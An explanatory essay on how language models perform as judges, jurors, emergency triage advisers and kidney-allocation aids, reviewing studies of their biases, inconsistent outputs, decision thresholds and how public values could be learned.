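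In a third test, the models did not repeat the human prejudice of thinking less well of a sexual assault victim who first consented and then wanted to stop. The two models that rated both situations gave the victim the same score whether or not she had consented at first. However, this was the highest possible score, so the scale may have hidden a difference.

NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty, but they showed the same psychological biases.

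Hebrew University researchers Dover and Lerman compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by AI models with those of about 1,000 people. The decisions involved matters such as how much to lend a business owner or whether to trust a babysitter, not legal cases. According to GlobeNewswire's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), changing only a person's age, religion or gender altered some of the models' decisions, and these biases were more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. Some models rewarded a trait that others penalized, so if a court switched to another supplier's model, different people could win their cases.

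Models are also inconsistent at some legal tasks. A US appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Many disputes similarly depend on what a word means, and Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and differed from people's.

A model unaffected by sympathy may still be swayed by a clever argument. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study that found AI judges can be "very persuadable". Human judges are persuadable too, but a lawyer cannot rehearse in front of the judge who will hear the case. If a court used a publicly available model, a lawyer could try hundreds of versions of an argument on it before the hearing and keep the one that worked best. This would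 favor clients who could pay for the preparation, and the same wording might work in every court that used the model.

### Is sympathy a moral skill or a bias?

Posner and Saran believe that judges' willingness to depart from rules is a skill. In a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can set a rule aside when following it would have bad moral or social consequences. They also doubt that there are many cases where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud a judge's thinking.

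Their main evidence is that GPT-4o decides like a law student. They argue that if experienced judges are better than students, such a machine must be worse than a judge. Posner asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because experience may teach judges some bad habits even as it makes them better at running a trial or spotting a lying witness. Showing that sympathy is a skill would require evidence that it improved their rulings, which the war crimes experiment did not measure.

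The opposing view is that sympathy is a bias. Klerman and Spamann call it legally irrelevant, and Liu starts from the ideal that traits unrelated to the crime should not affect justice. Sympathy is also uneven, and Liu cites research in which attractive defendants were treated more leniently and judges favored their own ethnic group. A formalist can add that legislators should change a bad rule openly for everyone, because a judge's quiet exception helps only the person who happened to get that judge.

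But legislators cannot foresee every case, and changing the law would come too late for the prisoner whose mail the prison delayed. His case is a good argument for equity because the judge can state the reason for the exception publicly and apply it to every prisoner in the same position. A defendant's likable manner is not that kind of reason. Since both the delayed mail and a likable manner can make a judge sympathetic, we cannot tell moral skill from bias with an experiment that varies only how sympathetic someone seems.

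In the war crimes appeal, the judges had to decide whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's ruling. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant might be a reason for a shorter sentence, but it is hard to see how it could make the ruling legally wrong, so GPT-4o's behavior seems easier to defend here than the judges'. In the contract experiment, the people's behavior seems easier to defend, because most of them could accept real hardship as a reason if they were in the other party's place.

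A better test would vary morally relevant facts and likability separately. If judges have a skill that models lack, they should respond more to the morally relevant facts than to likability, make exceptions in mostly the same cases as one another, and be able to convince colleagues with their reasons. Those cases and reasons would also be useful training data. Court opinions teach a model the rules, but to balance law and justice, it also needs examples of when people think, on reflection, that a rule should not be followed.

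## Emergency triage: how bad is a missed emergency?

Triage means deciding who needs care first. A nurse in an emergency department has little time and information to judge how urgent a new patient's case is, and can make two kinds of mistake. Undertriage means rating patients as less urgent than they are, so someone with bleeding in the brain may sit in the waiting room. Overtriage means rating them as more urgent than they are, which takes beds and staff away from others.

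Trying harder to avoid missed emergencies usually leads to more false alarms, and vice versa, so triage requires a value judgment about how much worse a missed emergency is. A language model makes the same judgment when someone asks it whether they should go to the hospital, often without instructions on how to weigh the two mistakes.

### How often nurses misjudge urgency

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses there sorted patients into five levels with the Emergency Severity Index, the system that more than 70 percent of US emergency departments use. The researchers compared the level each nurse chose with the care the patient later received, such as a breathing tube or a bed in intensive care. By this measure, nurses undertriaged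 3.3 percent of patients and overtriaged 28.9 percent.

The undertriage figure is low partly because few patients are critically ill. Among those who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses placed only 66 percent in the top two levels. This standard is hard on nurses because it relies on facts that emerged later, and some patients get worse after triage. A newer version of the index has since come out.

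Nurses were 18.5 percent more likely to undertriage Black patients than white patients, after adjustment for differences such as age, vital signs and other illnesses. They were also slightly more likely to overtriage Black patients. But *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, which covers about 75,000 visits for mental and behavioral health, reports similar undertriage rates for Black children (8.3 percent) and white children (8.5 percent). The rate was higher for patients who preferred Spanish (10.4 percent) than for those who preferred English (8.3 percent).

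Undertriage, or rating patients as less urgent than they are, can delay treatment. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, a tear in the aorta or bleeding around the brain. They estimate that nurses undertriaged 36.7 percent of these patients, including some placed in the second-highest urgency level. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta spent 64 minutes longer in the emergency department before further care. Some of these tears kill 0.5 to 2 percent of patients for each hour after symptoms start.

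Undertriaged heart attack patients had no meaningful delay. The hospitals required nurses to quickly arrange a heart tracing for possible heart attacks, and patients got one within about five minutes whatever their triage level. In effect, the hospitals had decided in advance that missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary tracing.

### ChatGPT Health and the two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that gives health advice directly to the public, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests, and made 16 variants of each version. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, and some added a misleading remark from a friend or an obstacle such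 as poor insurance. For each variant, the tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the correct answers.

In 64 of the 960 conversations, the patient clearly had an emergency. The tool told 33 of these patients, or 52 percent, to see a doctor within a day or two. It also recommended more care than needed for 65 percent of patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

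All 64 conversations involved either a serious asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one answer, the tool correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then played it down. The tool missed no emergencies in an additional test of 128 conversations, which covered four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

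The 52 percent figure therefore covers only two difficult conditions. It also can't be compared with the nurses' 3.3 percent, which covers every patient who came in. Nurses failed to give high priority to 34 percent of critically ill patients, which is a closer comparison, but nobody gave them the same cases as the tool.

Irrelevant details also changed the tool's behavior. In one case, a patient described suicidal thoughts, and the tool showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 variants of the case without test results. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't make suicide less likely, the banner never appeared.

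Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame many of the missed emergencies on the test's format. The original prompt required a single letter from A to D and discouraged clarifying questions. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed a similar pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

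This is good evidence that the format can cause failures, but it doesn't show that the format explains all of ChatGPT Health's failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the tool itself because it was unavailable in their region. When they removed the restrictions from the original prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

### Good rankings, poor decisions

A tool can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognize the danger, or because it requires too much certainty before sending anyone to the hospital. Better medical knowledge would help with the first problem, but the second calls for different priorities. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the ChatGPT Health cases to find out which problem was more important.

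Several language models received each case and answered two questions about it in separate conversations. One was how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with no mention of costs or decisions. The other was whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.

The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the probabilities ranked patients. If we randomly pick one patient who needs emergency care and one who doesn't, the AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to the patient who needs care, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

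The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health ran on at the time of the test. These scores depend on the same two emergency conditions, so they are weak evidence about other emergencies. On a wider set of 1,248 cases, the models scored 0.88 to 0.94 when set to reason at length. This set added textbook emergencies and counted a patient as an emergency if the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the hospital immediately.

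As with bail scores, a good ranking can still lead to bad decisions if the threshold is wrong. If a model halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, but a rule that sends everyone above 50 percent to the hospital would send nobody.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost ratio. Let r be how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, and let p be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. If a needless referral costs 1, the expected costs are:

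- p × r for keeping the patient at home, which is a mistake only if there is an emergency
- (1 − p) × 1 for sending the patient to the hospital, which is a mistake only if there is no emergency

Sending the patient is better when p × r is greater than 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + r) > 1, so the threshold is:

p* = 1/(1 + r)

| Cost ratio (r) | Send the patient if the probability is above | Advice for a patient with a 12 percent probability |
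|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | Stay at home |
| 1 | 50% | Stay at home |
| 5 | 17% | Stay at home |
| 10 | 9% | Go to the hospital |
| 100 | 1% | Go to the hospital |

Two doctors can agree that a patient has a 12 percent chance of needing emergency care and still give opposite advice, without either making a medical error. This can happen if one thinks a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless visit and the other thinks it is ten times as bad.

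If 11 patients each have a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, about one will have an emergency and ten will not. Someone with a ratio of 10 is therefore willing to accept up to ten needless visits to catch one more emergency.

The formula assumes that all missed emergencies are equally bad, although missed meningitis is usually worse than a missed fracture. It also assumes that the probabilities are accurate.

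### The ratios inside the models

Yamin and colleagues used the formula in reverse to work out each model's default ratio. They found the threshold that best explained the model's yes-or-no decisions, given the probabilities it had stated for the same patients. For example, a model that sends patients to the hospital whenever it puts their risk above 20 percent behaves as if a missed emergency is four times as bad as a needless visit. A single threshold usually explained 80 to 100 percent of a model's decisions.

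The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Without instructions about priorities, all of them gave more weight to missed emergencies than to needless visits, but the ratio between the two weights varied widely. A hospital that installs such a model without specifying this ratio therefore adopts a value judgment that nobody there chose and that may change when it switches models.

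ChatGPT Health's results seemed to reflect the opposite priority. It caught 48 percent of the clear emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to the hospital needlessly. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12 to 28 percent.

These inferred ratios can mislead because they assume that each model's stated probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives real emergencies a probability of only 10 percent and sends patients to the hospital above 15 percent. Its inferred ratio is almost 6, which looks cautious, yet it misses every one of those emergencies. This matters here because most of the models' probabilities did not match how often patients needed emergency care.

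Yamin and colleagues then told the models how to weigh a missed emergency against a needless visit, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When told that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50 percent more of the clear emergencies without making more needless referrals. On the wider set of cases, it caught about 30 percent more, with slightly more needless referrals.

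Other models also generally moved in the intended direction, though not always far enough. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the ratios when they used little or no reasoning. The Claude models changed less than the instructions required, especially at extreme ratios.

The researchers caution that ChatGPT Health's threshold cannot explain the whole failure, because the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false alarm rate. It may not have applied any single ratio consistently. The researchers also could not test the original version of ChatGPT Health, which is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

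The improvement in GPT-5-mini fits the first caveat. A lower threshold alone should increase both detected emergencies and false alarms, but false alarms did not increase on the clear cases. The new prompt also told the model that it had training in decision analysis and should minimize expected cost, which may have made its decisions more consistent with its own probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that better instructions can prevent many missed emergencies, but not that the ratio alone caused the improvement.

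Differences in medical ability also matter. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8 percent of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. ChatGPT-5.5 also had the lowest overtriage rate across all cases, by a small margin. If the models differed only in how heavily they weighted missed emergencies against false alarms, the one that missed the fewest emergencies should have raised the most false alarms.

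### Race, income and housing

A fair weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms would not help much if a model applied it differently to different groups. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case had one version without social details and 23 that labeled the patient by characteristics such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation, with the medical facts unchanged. The questions covered how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, where to treat them and whether they needed a mental health assessment.

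The labels had little effect on urgency. Only two models showed significant differences, and these were about 3 percent. The effect on recommendations for mental health assessments was much larger. GPT-4o, for example, was 73 percent more likely to recommend one for patients labeled homeless than for unlabeled patients.

The final version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 1,000 cases with 32 versions of each and collected more than 1.7 million answers. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for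 LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67 percent of GPT-4o's cases but did not eliminate it.

The California nurses more often underestimated the urgency of Black patients' cases, while these models rated them as slightly more urgent than other patients' cases. Extra caution may protect some patients, but it can harm others if it leads to an unnecessary invasive procedure. The experiments don't show whether the models judged some groups to be at higher risk or weighed missed emergencies against false alarms differently for them.

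Some differences in treatment could be justified. A homeless patient may have nowhere to rest and no easy way to return if they get worse, so a doctor might reasonably keep them in the hospital. It is much harder to justify giving a scan to a rich patient but not to a poor patient with the same symptoms. A model should therefore consider how a patient's circumstances affect the care they need, without treating a label like "homeless" or "rich" as a reason in itself.

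The ChatGPT Health test found no significant racial difference, but it was too small to rule one out. The tool undertriaged 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients in the clear cases. The data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

Removing race from the prompt might not prevent bias, because a patient's neighborhood or way of speaking could reveal much of the same information. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly tested direct forms of bias and rarely examined subtle clues in patients' descriptions.

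### Better diagnosis still needs a value judgment

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. In 325 emergency department cases, the system was right 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for the physicians.

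The advantage is large, but the study did not include the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such complex cases. Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt was right in 78.9 percent of these cases, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO raised accuracy by about four percentage points and reduced the cost by about $3,000.

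The cost ratio matters for patients whose probability of having an emergency lies between the thresholds people might reasonably choose. Better diagnosis should leave fewer patients in that range. If a doctor or machine could be certain whether each patient had an emergency, every ratio in the table would lead to the same advice. But some patients will remain in that range, because early symptoms can be ambiguous and patients can get worse unexpectedly.

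The Microsoft study cannot show how well the system would handle these patients. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the emergency cases came from patients who had been admitted to the hospital and had a final diagnosis. The sample left out people doctors sent home, so it cannot show how often the system would send healthy people to the hospital. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct, not whether the treatment was safe or the patient recovered. Microsoft plans another study with patients at a Boston hospital.

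Ordering tests involves another value judgment. Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas* describes how MAI-DxO weighs the information a test would provide against its cost. If another $3,000 of tests per patient raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by four percentage points, each additional correct diagnosis would cost $75,000. That might be worth paying to find a curable cancer but not to identify a harmless rash, and greater diagnostic skill would not settle how much a hospital should spend.

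### Who should set the ratio?

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right everywhere. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, a worried parent and a public insurer could reasonably choose different ones. They suggest that a hospital's clinicians choose a ratio and review a sample of local cases to find the threshold the model needs to achieve it. Setting the threshold this way would also partly correct for inaccurate probabilities, as long as the model still ranked patients well. If nobody has stated a ratio, the system should prompt for one or use an explicit default that favors safety.

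Clinicians know what happens when a patient arrives too late, and they see how overcrowding affects everyone else. But like the bail judges in Kentucky, they may also want to avoid blame. A missed emergency can lead to a lawsuit, whereas few people complain about an unnecessary visit. The tool's maker has a similar reason to be too cautious, while an insurer that pays for the visits has a reason to be too lax.

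Patients have the strongest claim to decide about risks to themselves, since they are the ones who might die, but a needless visit also makes other patients wait longer. If everyone used a ratio of 100, people with a 2 percent chance of an emergency would fill the waiting room, and a nurse might take longer to reach someone with a torn aorta. Sax and colleagues leave open the best balance between undertriage and overtriage, because it depends on how much harm each mistake causes.

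A hospital or health service could reasonably set a minimum level of caution for everyone, after consulting clinicians and the public, and let patients ask for more or less caution when the decision mainly affects them. Clinicians and researchers can estimate the harm from late treatment and overcrowding, but the public should have a say in how to weigh one against the other. A simple way to learn the public's view is to ask people how many needless visits they would accept to catch one more case of meningitis. Their answers would be more considered if they first learned what happens to patients who make a needless visit and to patients whose meningitis is missed.

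Learning the ratio from people's past choices would be riskier. Someone without insurance may stay home with chest pain because they can't afford the bill. A model trained on that choice could treat poor patients as caring less about missed emergencies, much as the hospital algorithm that predicted costs treated lower spending as a sign of better health. It would then advise poor patients to stay home at the same level of risk at which it would send a richer patient to the hospital.

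## Kidney allocation: learning from choices between patients

A hospital can ask people directly how many needless visits they would accept to catch one more emergency. Asking them how to allocate kidneys is harder, because many factors may matter, such as age, dependents and time on the waiting list, and few people can say how much weight each should have. Researchers have therefore shown people pairs of patients, asked which patient in each pair should get a kidney, and worked out the weights from their choices.

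### How kidney exchange works

Roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2020, according to *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021). The paper describes a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. because a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney and no time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others.

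Living people can also donate, since most of us have two kidneys and need only one. In an exchange, a husband who can't donate to his own wife might give a kidney to a stranger, whose sister gives one to the wife. Surgeons perform all the transplants in an exchange at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. This limits most exchanges to two to four patient-donor pairs. A donor who has no patient of their own can also start a chain, in which each patient's original donor gives a kidney to the next patient.

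Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use software to search for the best combination of swaps. Most exchanges also give each possible transplant a weight, so that some patients have priority over others. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) observe that committees often set these weights in an ad hoc way that outsiders can't follow.

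### From survey answers to a tie-breaking rule

Freedman and colleagues tried learning the weights from the public. They first asked 100 online participants to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often, with 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Dependents (18 to 5) and criminal records (9 to 4) were mentioned much less, so the researchers kept only the top three.

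They then gave each of the three facts two possible values, which made eight types of patient. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. From these 8,092 choices, the researchers calculated a score for each type.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
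| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The estimated share of people who would choose one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. By this estimate, people would choose a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission over a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker about 70 percent of the time (0.236 / 0.339). People therefore counted heavy drinking against a patient more than cancer in remission.

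Finally, Freedman and colleagues put the scores into the matching software. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks, from the solutions that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. The scores only break ties, so the program would always choose five transplants over four, even if the four patients were younger and had small children. The researchers set this limit because they had never asked anyone to weigh one patient against two.

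Using the scores to break ties had a large effect in simulations of five years of daily matching. Without the scores, the software matched about 62 percent of patients of each type. With them, it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type, while the overall share of patients matched stayed about the same.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A 70-year-old heavy drinker in an easily matched pair lost little. How much the public's values affected a patient therefore depended mostly on the pair's blood types, which have nothing to do with anyone's moral views.

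Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Real patients are of all ages, not just 30 or 70, and the participants had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### What a 69 percent chance means

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. When patients differ in several features, researchers often write it like this:

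ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ β × (A − B)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that someone chooses patient A or patient B, and ln is the natural logarithm. For each feature, A − B is the difference between the two patients and β is the feature's weight. Σ means adding up the results for all features. Here is an example with invented weights.

| Feature | Weight (β) | Patient A | Patient B | β × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
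| Years of life gained | 0.06 | 20 | 10 | +0.6 |
| Child dependents | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | −0.2 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | | +0.8 |

The total of 0.8 is the difference between the patients' scores. Undoing the logarithm gives e^0.8, or about 2.23, so people are 2.23 times as likely to choose A as B. The chance of choosing A is therefore 2.23/3.23, or 69 percent. If the scores were equal, it would be 50 percent.

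A figure of 69 percent could reflect a disagreement about values, with 69 out of 100 people firmly preferring A and 31 firmly preferring B. It could also reflect noise, with everyone wavering and picking A about 69 percent of the time. Researchers can't tell which from a survey in which each person answers only once. Software that always picks the higher score gives A the kidney either way, and the 31 percent have no influence on the result.

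The scores also reflect how predictable a choice is, which is a poor proxy for how much it matters. If two patients were identical except that one would live a month longer, nearly everyone might choose the one who would live longer, and the model would put their scores far apart even though little was at stake. This did little harm in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, because the software used the scores only to break ties. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. The problem would matter a great deal if an exchange used the scores to decide whether one patient should count for more than two others. One alternative is to ask people about outcomes for the whole system instead of about individual patients.

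### Reasoning that doesn't fit simple weights

The model assumes that each feature has a fixed weight, so a second child adds as much as the first. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and found that many did not reason this way. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2020 study, so some of the best evidence against the method comes from people who helped develop it.

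Ten of the 20 people used cutoffs or other rules that a fixed weight can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them compared one child losing a parent with two children losing a parent and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

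How much a feature mattered could also depend on the rest of the case. One person gave more weight to waiting time when the two patients were otherwise similar. When a choice was hard, some people chose based on a single feature and others gave each patient points. Most said that adding up weights described their thinking well, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

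In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that can learn such rules. They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people's choices between kidney patients. The new models and models with simple weights both predicted about 90 percent of choices correctly. In one participant's new model, years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. That model predicted 78 percent of the participant's choices correctly, compared with 76 percent for simple weights.

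A model can therefore predict people's choices well and still be wrong about their reasons, and the error may show up only in unusual cases. In one of the two surveys behind these models, no patient had more than two children. A model with a fixed weight per child would give a parent of six three times the advantage of a parent of two, while someone who cares only whether a patient has children would treat them the same. A wrong rule is also easier to spot when people can read it and say whether it is the one they use.

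### Which answer should a machine learn?

People also change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants to make the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one of their two studies, participants gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney. They did so only 86 to 88 percent of the time in cases that divided the group, which are the ones where a hospital would most want guidance.

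Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time. On average, 6 to 20 percent of a person's answers to the same case differed from their usual answer, meaning the one they gave more often, depending on the case. Random answers would differ from the usual one only about 34 to 38 percent of the time, so the highest average, 20 percent, is more than half the rate expected from guessing.

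Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks. People changed their answers more often when the choice was hard by their own standards and when they considered more features. They were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide.

The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were inconsistent both in their answers and in how they weighed features than for consistent people. Predictions for the most inconsistent people also tended to get worse over time. A system trained this way would represent some people's values much better than others', and it might badly represent some of those who think hardest about difficult cases.

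If someone choosing between the same two patients picks A on Monday and B on Thursday, a machine could learn the earlier answer, the later one or neither. The later answer is better if the person has thought it over, but not if they have grown tired of the survey. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose choices were more consistent came to rely on fewer features over time, and note that this could reflect either fatigue or clearer views. They conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

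If the changes are just noise, averaging a person's answers will remove much of it. If they might reflect a change of mind, the simplest remedy is to show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. If the person is still torn, the machine should learn that they have no settled preference, because a confident prediction either way would misrepresent them.

These participants were members of the public making imaginary choices over a couple of weeks. Transplant doctors might be more consistent, and anyone's views could change more over several years.

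### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that a machine should learn people's considered judgments, by correcting their answers for ignorance, confusion and bias.

 

The idea comes from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. A 1976 study supported his claim.

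They suggest a different experiment for each source of error:

- To measure ignorance, researchers would give people different amounts of information and see how their choices change.
- To measure confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and check whether a feature's weight jumps when there is more to read.
- To reduce bias, they would leave out features such as race, then check whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney.

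The surgeon at 3 a.m. could then consult a model of his own corrected judgments. If its answer differed from his, he would have a reason to stop and think or call a colleague. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the doctor to keep the final decision, and they treat the model's answer as evidence, not proof, of what is right. They had not yet run all of these experiments when they published the proposal.

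The proposal depends on who decides what counts as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to hold people to their own standards, and this works well for some patient features. In their early surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Someone who says this but favors patients of one race has made a mistake by their own standard, so correcting it doesn't impose anyone else's values on them.

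Other cases are harder. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that being parents made them favor patients with children. If they would rather not be influenced by this, removing the influence corrects a bias. But another parent might say that raising children taught them how much a child loses when a parent dies. For that parent, the influence would be an insight, and a researcher who removed it would replace the parent's values with someone else's.

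Correcting for ignorance involves similar choices, because somebody has to decide what to tell people. Learning that addiction runs in families may make them more forgiving of a heavy drinker, while learning how often patients start drinking again may make them less so. Confusion can also be hard to identify, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge. The person who gave waiting time more weight when patients were otherwise similar was not confused, but could appear so in the proposed experiment.

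A reasonable rule would be to correct a person's judgment only if they accept the correction after hearing the case for it. This would catch many lapses and some prejudices, but not a prejudice that nearly everyone shares and defends. When people reject a correction, the remaining disagreement is about values. It needs a vote or a public decision, and calling the losing side biased would hide the disagreement.

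### Drinking and past crimes

This rule matters a great deal for factors such as drinking and crime. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. Most people in their surveys also wanted past smoking, drinking and drug use to count, but they were divided over criminal records.

The interviews suggest that people hold drinking against a patient for two reasons. Some think a heavy drinker is less likely to look after a new kidney. Doctors could check this prediction against what happens to similar patients or ask whether this patient has had treatment. If the prediction is wrong for a particular patient, the reason no longer applies. Others think that people who damaged their own health deserve a kidney less, which is a value judgment that medical evidence can't refute. A choice between two patients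 doesn't reveal which reason someone had, so a model trained only on choices could still penalize a recovered drinker whose outlook is excellent.

The case for counting past crimes is weaker. A court has already decided the offender's punishment, and being denied a kidney could amount to a death sentence that no judge imposed. Some interviewees also objected that criminal records reflect biases in the justice system. Supporters can reply that missing out on a scarce kidney is not a punishment, and that it is fair to prefer someone who has never harmed anyone. But a hospital that accepts this reply should state the preference openly in its policy rather than let it in through a model's weights.

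### Language models and the coin toss

Language models show preferences between kidney patients even without being trained on survey answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on the same choices that people had faced in earlier studies. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people had. Their choices were less predictable when patients differed in how many dependents they had, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer.

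The models differed more from people when features favored different patients. When comparing Freedman and colleagues' eight types of patient, people generally put age first but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient both drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Models in the legal experiments similarly followed either law or justice without balancing the two.

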